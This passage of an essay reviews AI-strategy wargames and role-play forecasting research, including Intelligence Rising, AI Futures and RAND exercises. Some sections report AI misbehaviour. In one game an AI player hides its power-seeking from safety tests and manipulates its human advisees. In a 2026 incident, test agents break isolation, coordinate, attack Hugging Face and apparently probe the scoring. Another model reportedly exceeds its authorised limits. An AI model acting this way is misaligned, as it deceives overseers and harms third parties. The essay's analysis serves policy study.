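After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with an account of the main events, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. The study therefore relies largely on the memories of the three facilitators. A fourth co-author, Alexander Saeri, who wasn't a facilitator, gave each of them their own old forms to reread. Each then separately listed lessons for policy-makers, recurring storylines and how their own views had changed. The three then met and sorted their notes into clusters.

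The three facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, but they had been exchanging lessons for years, so the lists were not independent. The study's phrase "in most games" reflects their shared impression, not a count. That impression may also give too much weight to dramatic games, since people tend to remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one in which the teams argued about visas.

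### Racing, spying and late treaties

When all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced one another. In most games, governments joined in by giving their own companies money, contracts or other support. In a large minority of games, the governments competed directly, often after nationalising a company because the companies were better at AI research.

Teams usually sided with others from their own country. The China and Tencent players spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to. The American companies generally supported the US government but often wanted something in return, such as lenient regulation, and they hid actions from their government much more often than the Chinese companies did. When the US government partnered with a company late in the game, the company often kept the final say over deployment while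 the government provided military protection.

Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but those aiming for radically transformative AI put most of their research capacity into making their systems more powerful. They then rushed to add the missing safety technologies near the end.

Theft was among the most common events in all the games. Teams stole research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and victims often found out only in the last turns that a rival had everything they had built. Surprisingly often, one bloc had the best AI late in the game and the other had the best hackers. The facilitators suspect that building up cyber power is more destabilising than building up an army, possibly because players could build up cyber power in secret.

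In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. Players used cyberattacks, troops, autonomous weapons and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. War never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave everyone a reason to deploy quickly. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power. This set the American companies back considerably but didn't stop AI progress.

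Several teams often developed radically transformative AI on the same final turn. The study calls this "winners take all", although one unsafe system was enough to make the exercise end badly.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or to develop it jointly. When the facilitator secretly asked the parties whether they would comply, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually chose to cheat. Other races led to negotiations in the last turns, but the two governments usually ran out of time before they agreed on terms. A training limit negotiated this late would be discussed when one side had almost finished the model the limit was meant to prevent.

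Governments responded slowly throughout. Players on government teams tended to deal with harms from the previous generation of AI, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance while the companies were automating large numbers of jobs. In a typical example, global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that acted firmly on AI safety early sometimes lost interest afterwards.

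The US team often used its limited actions to try to win the next election, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to break existing agreements. The damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

### Nobody delayed deployment

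No team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game, and many players already knew the arguments about AI risk.

Teams had little reason to wait on the last turn. A team that held back could not stop a rival from deploying and had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. Under the rules, a team also could not win through restraint alone.

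Players did sometimes stop earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams which paused development before reaching either form of radically transformative AI gained time to check that it was safe, and often avoided a catastrophe. No players stopped once they had the technology, so a treaty that takes effect only when a dangerous system is ready would require governments to stop at a stage when nobody in these games did.

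Almost every game had a champion of AI safety. Sometimes the champion was a player who became worried halfway through, and sometimes it may have been a team that wanted to improve its reputation. A champion often made the ending safer but didn't guarantee a good one if the other teams kept racing.

### What came before the good endings

Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and then agreed on a treaty with rigorous inspections, but this rarely happened. Sharing safety research also helped, even when some teams benefited without contributing.

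Safety measures were not enough if the losing side feared what the winner would do with a safe system. Suppose Alphabet is about to deploy an AI that has passed every test. The Chinese government might still attack, because it expects a safe American AI to do what Americans want, which could include ending Communist Party rule. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail for this reason. They came to think a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy, whoever develops advanced AI first.

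Each government would make the other a promise that applies if it wins the race. This is perhaps the most interesting idea in the study, because it addresses a conflict of interests that safety research would not remove. But the winner could break its promise, and the loser might by then be unable to do anything about it. The facilitators suggest building the promise into the AI system itself and letting the other side verify it. Each government would then have to let its main rival inspect its most secret project, which the facilitators describe as unprecedented.

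The parties would also have to agree on whose autonomy they were protecting. China doesn't accept Taiwan's, for example, and Russia is trying to annex parts of another state. Under an agreement that protected existing borders, both governments would have to give up a current ambition in return for protection against a future danger.

Over the years, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially one with an agreement to protect the autonomy of Western states. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and both as more responsible than the companies. The Chinese side was also easier to coordinate, since the government could nationalise Tencent with less trouble. However, most players came from Europe or the United States, so their portrayal of China largely reflected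 Western ideas about it.

### Two games with an unusually cautious government

One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise described two games in which the organisers had changed a government's character. The participant reported on only one run of each variant.

In the first game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. The United States and the companies behaved roughly as the participants expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

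The participant attributes this to the two governments' very different prospects if negotiations failed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each government values complete control of the future at 100, a half share at 50 and an AI takeover at 0. If humans stay in control of AI, the United States is six times as likely as China to win the race, because it has far more computing power.

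A cautious American government might think that a race has a 30% chance of ending in an AI takeover, a 60% chance of an American win and a 10% chance of a Chinese win. Racing is then worth 60 to Washington and 10 to Beijing. If a pause would remove the danger, both governments prefer any split of the future that gives the United States more than 60 and China more than 10. Washington can offer 75 to 25, or even 85 to 15, and Beijing should accept. In the first game, China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

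If the American government thinks the chance of a takeover is only 2%, racing is worth 84 to it (six-sevenths of 98), so it will refuse the 75 that a cautious government would have offered to accept.

| | American view of takeover risk | Value of racing to the US | US response to a 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious United States | 30% | 60 | Accepts |
| Cautious China only | 2% | 84 | Refuses |

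The participant concludes that a cautious China has nothing to offer a leading United States that doesn't care about takeover risk, even if China is ahead in safety research. On these numbers, though, it does have something to offer. If Beijing still believes the risk is 30%, racing is worth only 10 to it, and a split of 87 to 13 would leave both governments better off by their own estimates. But in the scenario, China found American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction, and 87 to 13 comes close to dominance. China could therefore reduce the risk of extinction only by accepting the American dominance it was also determined to avoid.

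Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected that China could have played more boldly. He agreed that its position was difficult but wanted to rerun the game with China pushing for a deal earlier. In the example, a Chinese threat that credibly halved America's chance of winning would lower the value of racing from 84 to 42, and the 75–25 split would look attractive again. The threat would also raise the risk of the kind of attack that ended many games of Intelligence Rising. In any case, the game started late, which left China little time to try anything.

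The two games differed in other ways that could have affected the result. In the second game, the AI player's randomly drawn goals included a strong desire for power, within some ethical constraints. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Every important person had an AI adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to get what they wanted. The participant came away thinking that even an AI that obeys its written principles could be dangerous if it persuades people to rewrite them. If the AI had been less ambitious, a cautious China might have lost the negotiations while humanity kept control.

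At one point in an exercise, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, another month adds 2.5% to it. If strikes leave only a quarter of those chips, another month adds 10%. Taiwan can therefore become much more valuable to both sides during a war even if its chip production doesn't increase.

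### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After" exercises put all the participants on the same side, and nobody plays China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise. The exercise lasts two hours and is meant for 10 to 16 people, who play the cabinet-level officials that advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants represent the responsibilities of a position, such as Treasury Secretary, but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

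The scenario has two turns and is set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and that these agents are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. RAND's staff write both turns in advance, which makes the runs easy to compare but limits how far a group's decisions can change the story.

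The four runs began in spring 2025 and had 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials. Eleven of these officials were in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues pool the four discussions and don't compare the officials' choices with the analysts'.

The participants' preferred responses depended on who they thought was behind the attack:

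- If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread.

The United States could hardly ask China for help with computer networks in the same week that it was preparing to fight China near Taiwan. The participants looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

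Much of this disagreement was about who the attacker was. Once participants learned this in the second turn, those in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital and wished they already had a private channel to Beijing. The following year, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though nothing suggests that the exercise influenced the agreement.

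Even when participants knew who the attacker was, they still disagreed on some questions. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on what role civilians should play. Some participants wanted citizens to help, possibly by destroying machines that the AI might control. Others thought vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. More evidence about how crowds behave might narrow this dispute, but the participants had none available.

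#### Disagreements that a briefing could not settle

Another RAND scenario produced a more persistent split. In *Two Moonshots*, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.

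Participants who worried mainly about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who worried mainly about AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. The two groups gave nearly opposite advice even though they had read the same briefing and were advising the same president.

Factual disagreements still mattered. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had. Nobody could answer these questions within a week, the way investigators could in the cyberattack scenario. Even an answer might not have persuaded a participant who feared China more than AI.

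Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to judge whether AI was a fundamentally new biological threat or merely made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help under either view of AI and also in a pandemic that didn't involve AI.

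These reports cover 20 runs, a small part of the series. After the first report appeared, RAND's Rich Girven wrote that his colleagues had already completed 52 runs across nine scenarios. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### Officials in three European countries

RAND Europe used the same two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the results in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. At each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet.

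The crisis starts with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly funded the company that makes it. This gives the cabinet some leverage over the company, but also a reason not to use it, because acting against a national champion would mean admitting a mistake and accepting political and economic damage. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The leverage disappears, since punishing FlowGPT's maker would do nothing about a model anyone can run.

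Without clear thresholds agreed beforehand, participants spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine cybersecurity problem, when they could have been responding. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also disagreed about how widely to share intelligence with other countries, with options ranging from close allies only to a broad group that included potential adversaries.

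Two other recent projects address gaps in these designs. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research to examine what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which Democratic and Republican members of two House of Representatives committees played the American government against an active opponent. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

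### What recurs and what doesn't

The table covers the series that report enough detail for comparison. RAND and RAND Europe share a method, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and Intelligence Rising.

| Finding | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures games | RAND (US) | RAND Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot judge AI systems for themselves | Yes | Not reported, but companies' own tests missed the danger | Yes | Yes |
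| Cooperation between states starts too late | In most races | When only China was cautious | Participants wanted channels ready in advance | Yes |
| Governments agree to slow AI down | In a few games | When the US was cautious | No rival to negotiate with | No rival to negotiate with |
| Parties secretly break such agreements | Usually at least one | The pause succeeded | Not tested | Not tested |
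| AI gains control by persuading people | No AI player | In one game | No AI player | No AI player |

The most consistent finding is that governments know too little about AI to judge what developers tell them. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recommend that states form a technical view independent of company lobbyists, and participants in the American and European crisis exercises asked for much the same ability. But the designs of the exercises encouraged this result. Intelligence Rising's rules let companies race ahead unless governments act early. RAND asks participants which capabilities they wish they had, and after two hours of being unable to identify an attacker, they will naturally ask for better tools to do so.

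Players also cooperated late in several of the exercises. In Intelligence Rising, governments had a decade or more, but they mostly used the time for other things and tended to start negotiating near the end. The AI Futures games and RAND's exercises begin when the crisis is close or already under way, so late cooperation in them is partly a result of the design. The Intelligence Rising result is therefore the most informative about players' habits.

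In both Intelligence Rising and the first AI Futures game, an agreement had a better chance if it promised the weaker side a place in the future. Intelligence Rising's facilitators call this autonomy, and the AI Futures participant describes it as a share of what comes afterwards. RAND's exercises could not produce such a bargain because the participants had nobody to bargain with.

Several findings come from only one series of exercises. American elections disrupted long-term plans in Intelligence Rising, which has a rule for elections and covers enough years for several to take place. The awkwardness of acting against a national champion came up only in the European exercises, whose designers had written it into the scenario. AI manipulation decided a game only when someone played the AI.

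The series' results differ most clearly on how much a cautious China can achieve. In Intelligence Rising, the games that China won were often those in which the players had reduced the safety risks as far as they could. In the AI Futures game, an even more cautious China failed completely. Both results may be reasonable, since China had years to catch up in Intelligence Rising and about nine months in the AI Futures game. Organisers could test this by rerunning the AI Futures game with the same Chinese government and five more years. Another run could include the bolder government that Kokotajlo wanted to see.

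## Whether players decide as the real actors would

Rerunning a game can show whether a different group of players would make the same choices, but not whether the real governments and companies would. The most direct test is to have people play out a past conflict without knowing how it turned out, then compare their decision with the real one. Nobody can do this for an AI take-off, but Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, did it for smaller conflicts in the early 2000s, partly with material from Armstrong's earlier experiments.

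### Conflicts with known outcomes

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used descriptions of six real conflicts, each with a list of three to six decisions that the parties might have made. Some participants, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same by email. Other students played the parties to the conflicts, and Green treated their decisions as forecasts.

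In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Each group of players had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read about their own role and then about the dispute, put on name badges and negotiated. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, they recorded which option on a list of possible decisions matched theirs. In 18 of 22 groups, it was the decision that the real nurses and managers had reached.

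*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more conflicts. The combined results below give the percentage of correct forecasts. They leave out one of the original six conflicts, about a drug company, because only one side took part.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Outsiders | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
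| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker that wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at British Steel, over building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
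| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in every conflict. On average they were right twice as often as the outsiders and the game theorists, who were hardly better than chance.

Pooling the groups improved the forecasts further. The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. In the takeover battle, for example, the right decision was the most common one, but only four groups in ten reached it, so an organiser who had run that game once would probably have got the wrong answer.

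These results surprise people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others interested in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had a similar surprise when they played the managers of rival generating companies to find out how a new market would work. They acted so differently from how they believed competitors would act that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". The difference between what the executives expected and what they did in their roles is a good reason to write down players' expectations before a game starts.

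### The critics and the replies

Eight conflicts is a small sample. Green points out that if role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the role-players would do better in all eight only about one time in 250 ((1/2)^8 = 1/256). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain these results, but the eight conflicts may not resemble others.

Two groups of commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. In reply, Green looked for the types that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as civil unrest, responses to a new competitor and disputes over a shared resource, and chose the three new conflicts partly to cover them. The game theorists' average rose to 39% on these three, but the role-players got 63%.

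The conflicts might also have been unusually hard for outsiders to judge, since puzzling cases make more interesting experiments. Armstrong (2002, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*) checked this by comparing the three conflicts that outsiders found easiest with the three they found hardest. Role-playing removed 48% of the errors in the easy ones and 50% in the hard ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain its advantage. Green still concedes that he chose situations with readily available information. Such a sample would be less likely to include secret disputes or ones that go on for years without a decision.

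Reviewers also thought that 21 game theorists were too few. Armstrong answered that surveys of expert opinion need only 5 to 20 people, because each expert draws on knowledge of many other people's behavior. Another reviewer objected that some groups had more time than others. Armstrong saw this as an advantage, because it lets researchers see whether such details change the result.

The comparison with game theorists is weak evidence about game theory itself. Five economics students read the experts' explanations of their forecasts and rated how far the experts had applied game theory on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. This doesn't affect the comparison between role-players and people who only read the briefing, which is the one an organiser mostly needs when deciding whether to hold a game.

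According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of the debate, the commentator Gary Bolton argued that role-playing itself depends on game theory, because the designer needs it to set up the roles. He is right to the extent that someone has to decide who the parties are and what they want, and these decisions affect the simulation. Leaving out the mediator, for example, would change the nurses' dispute.

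#### The answers on the list

The fixed lists of decisions are a more serious problem for applying these results to AI. The players knew the options before they negotiated and had to match their decision to one of them. Every list included the actual decision, and Green compiled most of the lists after the conflicts had ended. People choosing among three options can be right without thinking of anything new.

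Some of the answers counted as correct also matched the real decision only roughly. Green asked five people to rate every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, where 10 meant that it matched the real decision. In three of the eight conflicts, no option had a median rating of 10. One rater complained that the correct answer in the nurses' dispute was vague, because "a compromise is a subtle thing". The role-players still did better on this measure, averaging 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choice. This shows that their advantage doesn't depend on a strict definition of a correct answer, but the ratings can't show how they would have done without a list of options.

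#### Who did the research

The evidence comes almost entirely from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. Green took the role-playing results for four of his first six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject Green's paper because its results were surprising, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. In 2005 Green could still find no other research that compared the accuracy of these methods.

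Armstrong discusses the possibility that participants did what the researchers hoped they would. He cites an experiment suggesting that people in studies care more about looking good than about helping the experimenter. Green had promised to publish the game theorists' names, so that motive should have helped them. Armstrong also thinks someone who believes in game theory should repeat the study, and Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, says a replication by game theory's advocates would be valuable. The case for role-playing would be much stronger if a sceptic had got the same result.

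### Thinking oneself into a role

Asking one person to imagine being in the other side's position takes less effort than running a game. Green and Armstrong tested this common advice in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked participants to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation before predicting its decision. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and 103 second-year students were right 33% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. When groups of novices took the roles and dealt with one another, they were right 60% of the time.

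Role-playing is probably more accurate than imagining a role because a decision in a conflict depends on what the other side does first. A person who imagines being the union negotiator has to guess management's opening offer, the union's answer and management's response, while a role-player only has to react to the offer another player makes. Working in groups might also have helped the role-players, but Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that collaboration affected accuracy in the other methods.

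Exercises such as RAND's, in which nobody plays China, have the same problem. When participants say how Beijing would react to a blockade or an offer of help, they are doing what the naval students did. Their own side's decisions are better evidence, because the players make those together and under pressure. A survey that asks experts on AI what China would do if an American laboratory announced a breakthrough also has this problem. The experts may know a great deal about China, but no opposing player responds to their predictions.

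### From pay disputes to take-off

The comparison between methods is the main result that carries over to AI. If interaction helps people predict how a strike will end, it probably also helps them predict how two governments will negotiate a limit on AI training. The 62% figure, however, doesn't carry over.

Green's players worked from accurate descriptions. He interviewed the people involved in the employee's pay dispute and asked them to comment on his drafts, and the nurses' chief negotiator considered the material fair. But the designer of a game about 2032 has to invent the situation. The prediction fails if that situation never arises, even if the players decide exactly as the real governments would have.

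AI games also involve many decisions in a row. Suppose a scenario depends on five: a company hides a model, a rival steals it, a government nationalises the company, another government threatens an attack, and the two governments sign a treaty. If players get each decision right 62% of the time, and the chances are independent, they get the whole story right about 9% of the time (0.62^5). Guessing, at Green's average rate of 28%, would get it right about 0.2% of the time. The game is therefore far better than guessing but still very likely to get the whole story wrong, which is roughly Rubel's point about wars.

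The forecasting researcher George Wright suggested that role-playing may also work because it makes people realise that their own experience is relevant. Most students have argued about money or been treated unfairly at work, so they know more about the nurses' dispute than they think. If Wright is correct, role-playing should work less well for a take-off, since no player has owned something that could do the work of every engineer in the country. It should work better for the parts of a take-off that resemble ordinary life, such as a president's wish not to look weak before an election.

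Of the eight conflicts, only the dispute between Iraq and Syria was between governments. Nine in ten groups of students correctly predicted that Syria would release more water and that the two countries would not go to war. This is encouraging for a method that AI researchers use to study rival states, but the outsiders and the game theorists also did unusually well on that conflict, so it may just have been easier to predict.

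Experts can sometimes compare a conflict with similar ones from the past instead. Green found that forecasters who did this in a structured way were right 45% of the time, which is better than unaided judgement but worse than role-playing. Forecasters could compare negotiations over an AI treaty with past arms-control talks, but they have no past cases to compare with an AI take-off.

Organisers should also pay attention to outcomes that occur in a minority of runs. Before a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley, unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled. Role-players cancelled it in 42% of cases. Both methods wrongly predicted an agreement, but the role-play results gave good reason to prepare for a cancellation. Similarly, if two in five groups playing the same AI crisis ended with an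 attack on a data centre, the organiser should report that result as well as the majority outcome.

An organiser could bring Green's test somewhat closer to AI by writing up a finished dispute between an AI company and a government, disguising it and having people play it. The disguise would need to be good, because Green had to exclude anyone who recognised a conflict, and people who take part in AI exercises follow the news. Alternatively, players could act out a decision that is due in a few months, and the organiser could publish the results before it is made. Either test would show whether a student can decide as the head of an AI laboratory would, but not whether players can predict a superintelligence.

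### What a role does to judgement

The study behind Armstrong's example of the legal dispute, by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), shows that a role biases people's judgement towards their own side. As Green summarises it, the complainant's lawyers and the defendant's lawyers gave different estimates of a fair judgement because each side had interpreted the material in its own favour.

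The effect doesn't require an opponent. In an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961), people given identical sets of numbers made different forecasts depending on whether they had been told they were "cost analysts" or "sales analysts". Statman and Tyebjee repeated the study in 1985 with consistent results.

This bias may make a game more realistic. Real executives' roles presumably also lead them to judge their own companies' safety tests more kindly than an outsider would. If the player running Alphabet decides after an ambiguous test result that the model is safe enough, the real chief executive might well do the same.

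One example is Upjohn, the drug company that Green left out of his combined results. Its board had to decide what to do about Panalba, one of its drugs, when the company's interests conflicted with those of the people taking it. Nobody played the consumers. Only 34% of outsiders predicted what the board did, but 76% of the groups that played the board did the same thing. Green describes the real board's behaviour as self-interested. People playing an AI company's board may likewise do things that they would not predict or approve of as spectators.

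Game theorists also did well on Panalba, predicting the decision 84% of the time, which was better than the role-players and much better than they did in the other conflicts. When only one side has to decide, a game may add little to a good analysis of that side's interests. This result comes from a single conflict, but it is relevant to RAND's meetings of American officials, which resemble the Panalba case more than the nurses' dispute.

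The same bias makes players poor judges of facts. If the Alphabet team is asked in a debriefing how dangerous its model was, its answer will be biased by four hours of wanting to deploy it. The bias also affects games in which the players estimate each action's chance of success. Avin and colleagues cite both of the classic experiments and conclude that role-plays benefit from larger and more diverse groups. Diversity helps if different people play the same role in different runs, but it helps less within a single run, because five different people on the Alphabet team still all have Alphabet's interests.

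### Playing someone unfamiliar

Armstrong advises organisers to choose role-players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's results give this advice only weak support. In the steel dispute, he gave eight groups a "natural leader" as chairman and put people who were good with numbers in the financial and planning roles. Five of these groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups cast at random. He also recruited union negotiators, managers and professional mediators for two runs of the nurses' dispute. They negotiated for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, whereas students typically finished within an hour. When Green asked them what they thought would have happened, both groups chose the real decision. Two groups are too few to show much, but the professionals' slower negotiations may have been more realistic, even though the students'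 answers were about as good.

Green's students rarely had to imagine a political system they had never lived under, but players of Intelligence Rising often had to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that the mostly Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors, and that players' confidence was not a clear guide to the accuracy of their portrayals. Even a familiar system can be hard to play, and American players had trouble with switching presidents.

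Green, citing the psychologist Hal Arkes, calls the link between confidence and accuracy "tenuous", which is a particular problem for facilitators. If nobody in the room has worked for the Chinese government, the player who says most firmly that Beijing would never accept inspections will probably shape the game, whether or not that player is right.

Better briefings can help somewhat. Avin and colleagues wrote sheets on each organisation and character for the structured game, and they found games more useful when players arrived with more background knowledge. But a sheet written by Western designers can only convey their view of China. Running the same game with Chinese players in the Chinese roles would be more informative. If they also negotiated late and cheated on treaties, those patterns would look less like a Western guess. An organiser who couldn't arrange this could give specialists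 on China a written record of the Chinese team's decisions, without the players' explanations, and ask which seemed implausible.

### Language models as players

Using language models as players would make games faster and cheaper to run. An organiser could run a scenario a thousand times overnight and vary one condition at a time. The CSIS exercise for members of Congress already used an AI agent to play the Chinese government.

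In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams that advised on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The overall pattern of decisions was similar, but the models differed significantly from the experts on individual actions and could be more aggressive. When a model wrote out the team's discussion before deciding, the simulated advisers were far too agreeable. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated teams' decisions.

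That last result counts against using those models in games about opposed positions, because a pacifist and a sociopath who recommend much the same thing are in effect one player. The models in the study are now outdated, and newer ones may well portray such characters better, so organisers should repeat the test with whichever model they intend to use. This is easy enough to do by giving the model two characters who ought to disagree, running the scenario many times and checking whether they do.

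Even a model that passed would not necessarily be accurate. Green notes that combining forecasts helps only if the individual forecasts are more likely than chance to match the real outcome. Ten groups of students make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but a thousand runs of one model may all contain the same mistake. If the model has learned from Western newspapers that the Chinese government always rejects inspections, the organiser will get a very precise estimate of how those newspapers portray the government, which may differ from how it would act.

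Experts, outsiders and human role-players have all tried Green's conflicts, so a model's results could be compared with theirs. But Green published the descriptions on the internet and the answers in a journal, so both may have been in the model's training data. A fair test would need conflicts that ended after the model was trained.

### The games and the events of 2026

Two events in 2026 allow a rough comparison between AI exercises and reality. Neither is a test like Green's, because nobody gave players an accurate description of the situation beforehand.

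The first incident resembles RAND's scenario of a cyberattack with no known culprit. Somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which also published its investigation in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

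In RAND's exercise, the attacker's identity came out after a week, which is close to what happened in the real attack. RAND's designers had also treated AI agents acting on their own as a serious possibility more than a year before it. The exercise's premise was therefore more realistic than many people would have thought in spring 2025. But the real attack killed nobody, and no cabinet had to decide whether to prepare for war with China while investigators worked, so it provides no evidence on whether officials would behave as RAND's participants did.

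The real case also differed in that the developer identified its own agents as the source. This was convenient, but it meant that attribution depended on the company whose systems were responsible. A government facing a similar attack might have to ask several AI companies whether their agents had done it, and each would have a reason to hope that the answer was no. An organiser could add this problem to RAND's scenario by having someone play the company and decide whether to tell the cabinet what it knows.

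The second event seems to contradict the results of Intelligence Rising, in which no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

This is evidence against any suggestion that AI companies never hold a model back. A player who said "my company would delay the release" could now point to a real case, and a facilitator who thought this unrealistic would have to reconsider. The case also involves incentives that Intelligence Rising represents poorly. OpenAI can release a safer version later, and it had begun to release another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of the same month. It also had to consider customers and politicians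 who had just heard about the attack on Hugging Face. A team on the last turn of the game can't release a later version and doesn't have to answer to customers or politicians afterwards.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra is far less advanced than the AI in the finding. OpenAI risked losing some sales and perhaps part of its lead by waiting. Its decision looks more like the pauses some teams made earlier in the game. A company that waits when the delay costs a few months of revenue might still refuse to wait when it believes that the first to deploy will win permanently.

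A closer comparison would need a company that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead and knew that a rival was only weeks behind. If even one such company decided to wait, that would count heavily against the game's prediction. If it deployed, the players would look more realistic, though by then it might be too late to make much use of the result.

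## When a scenario stops being informative

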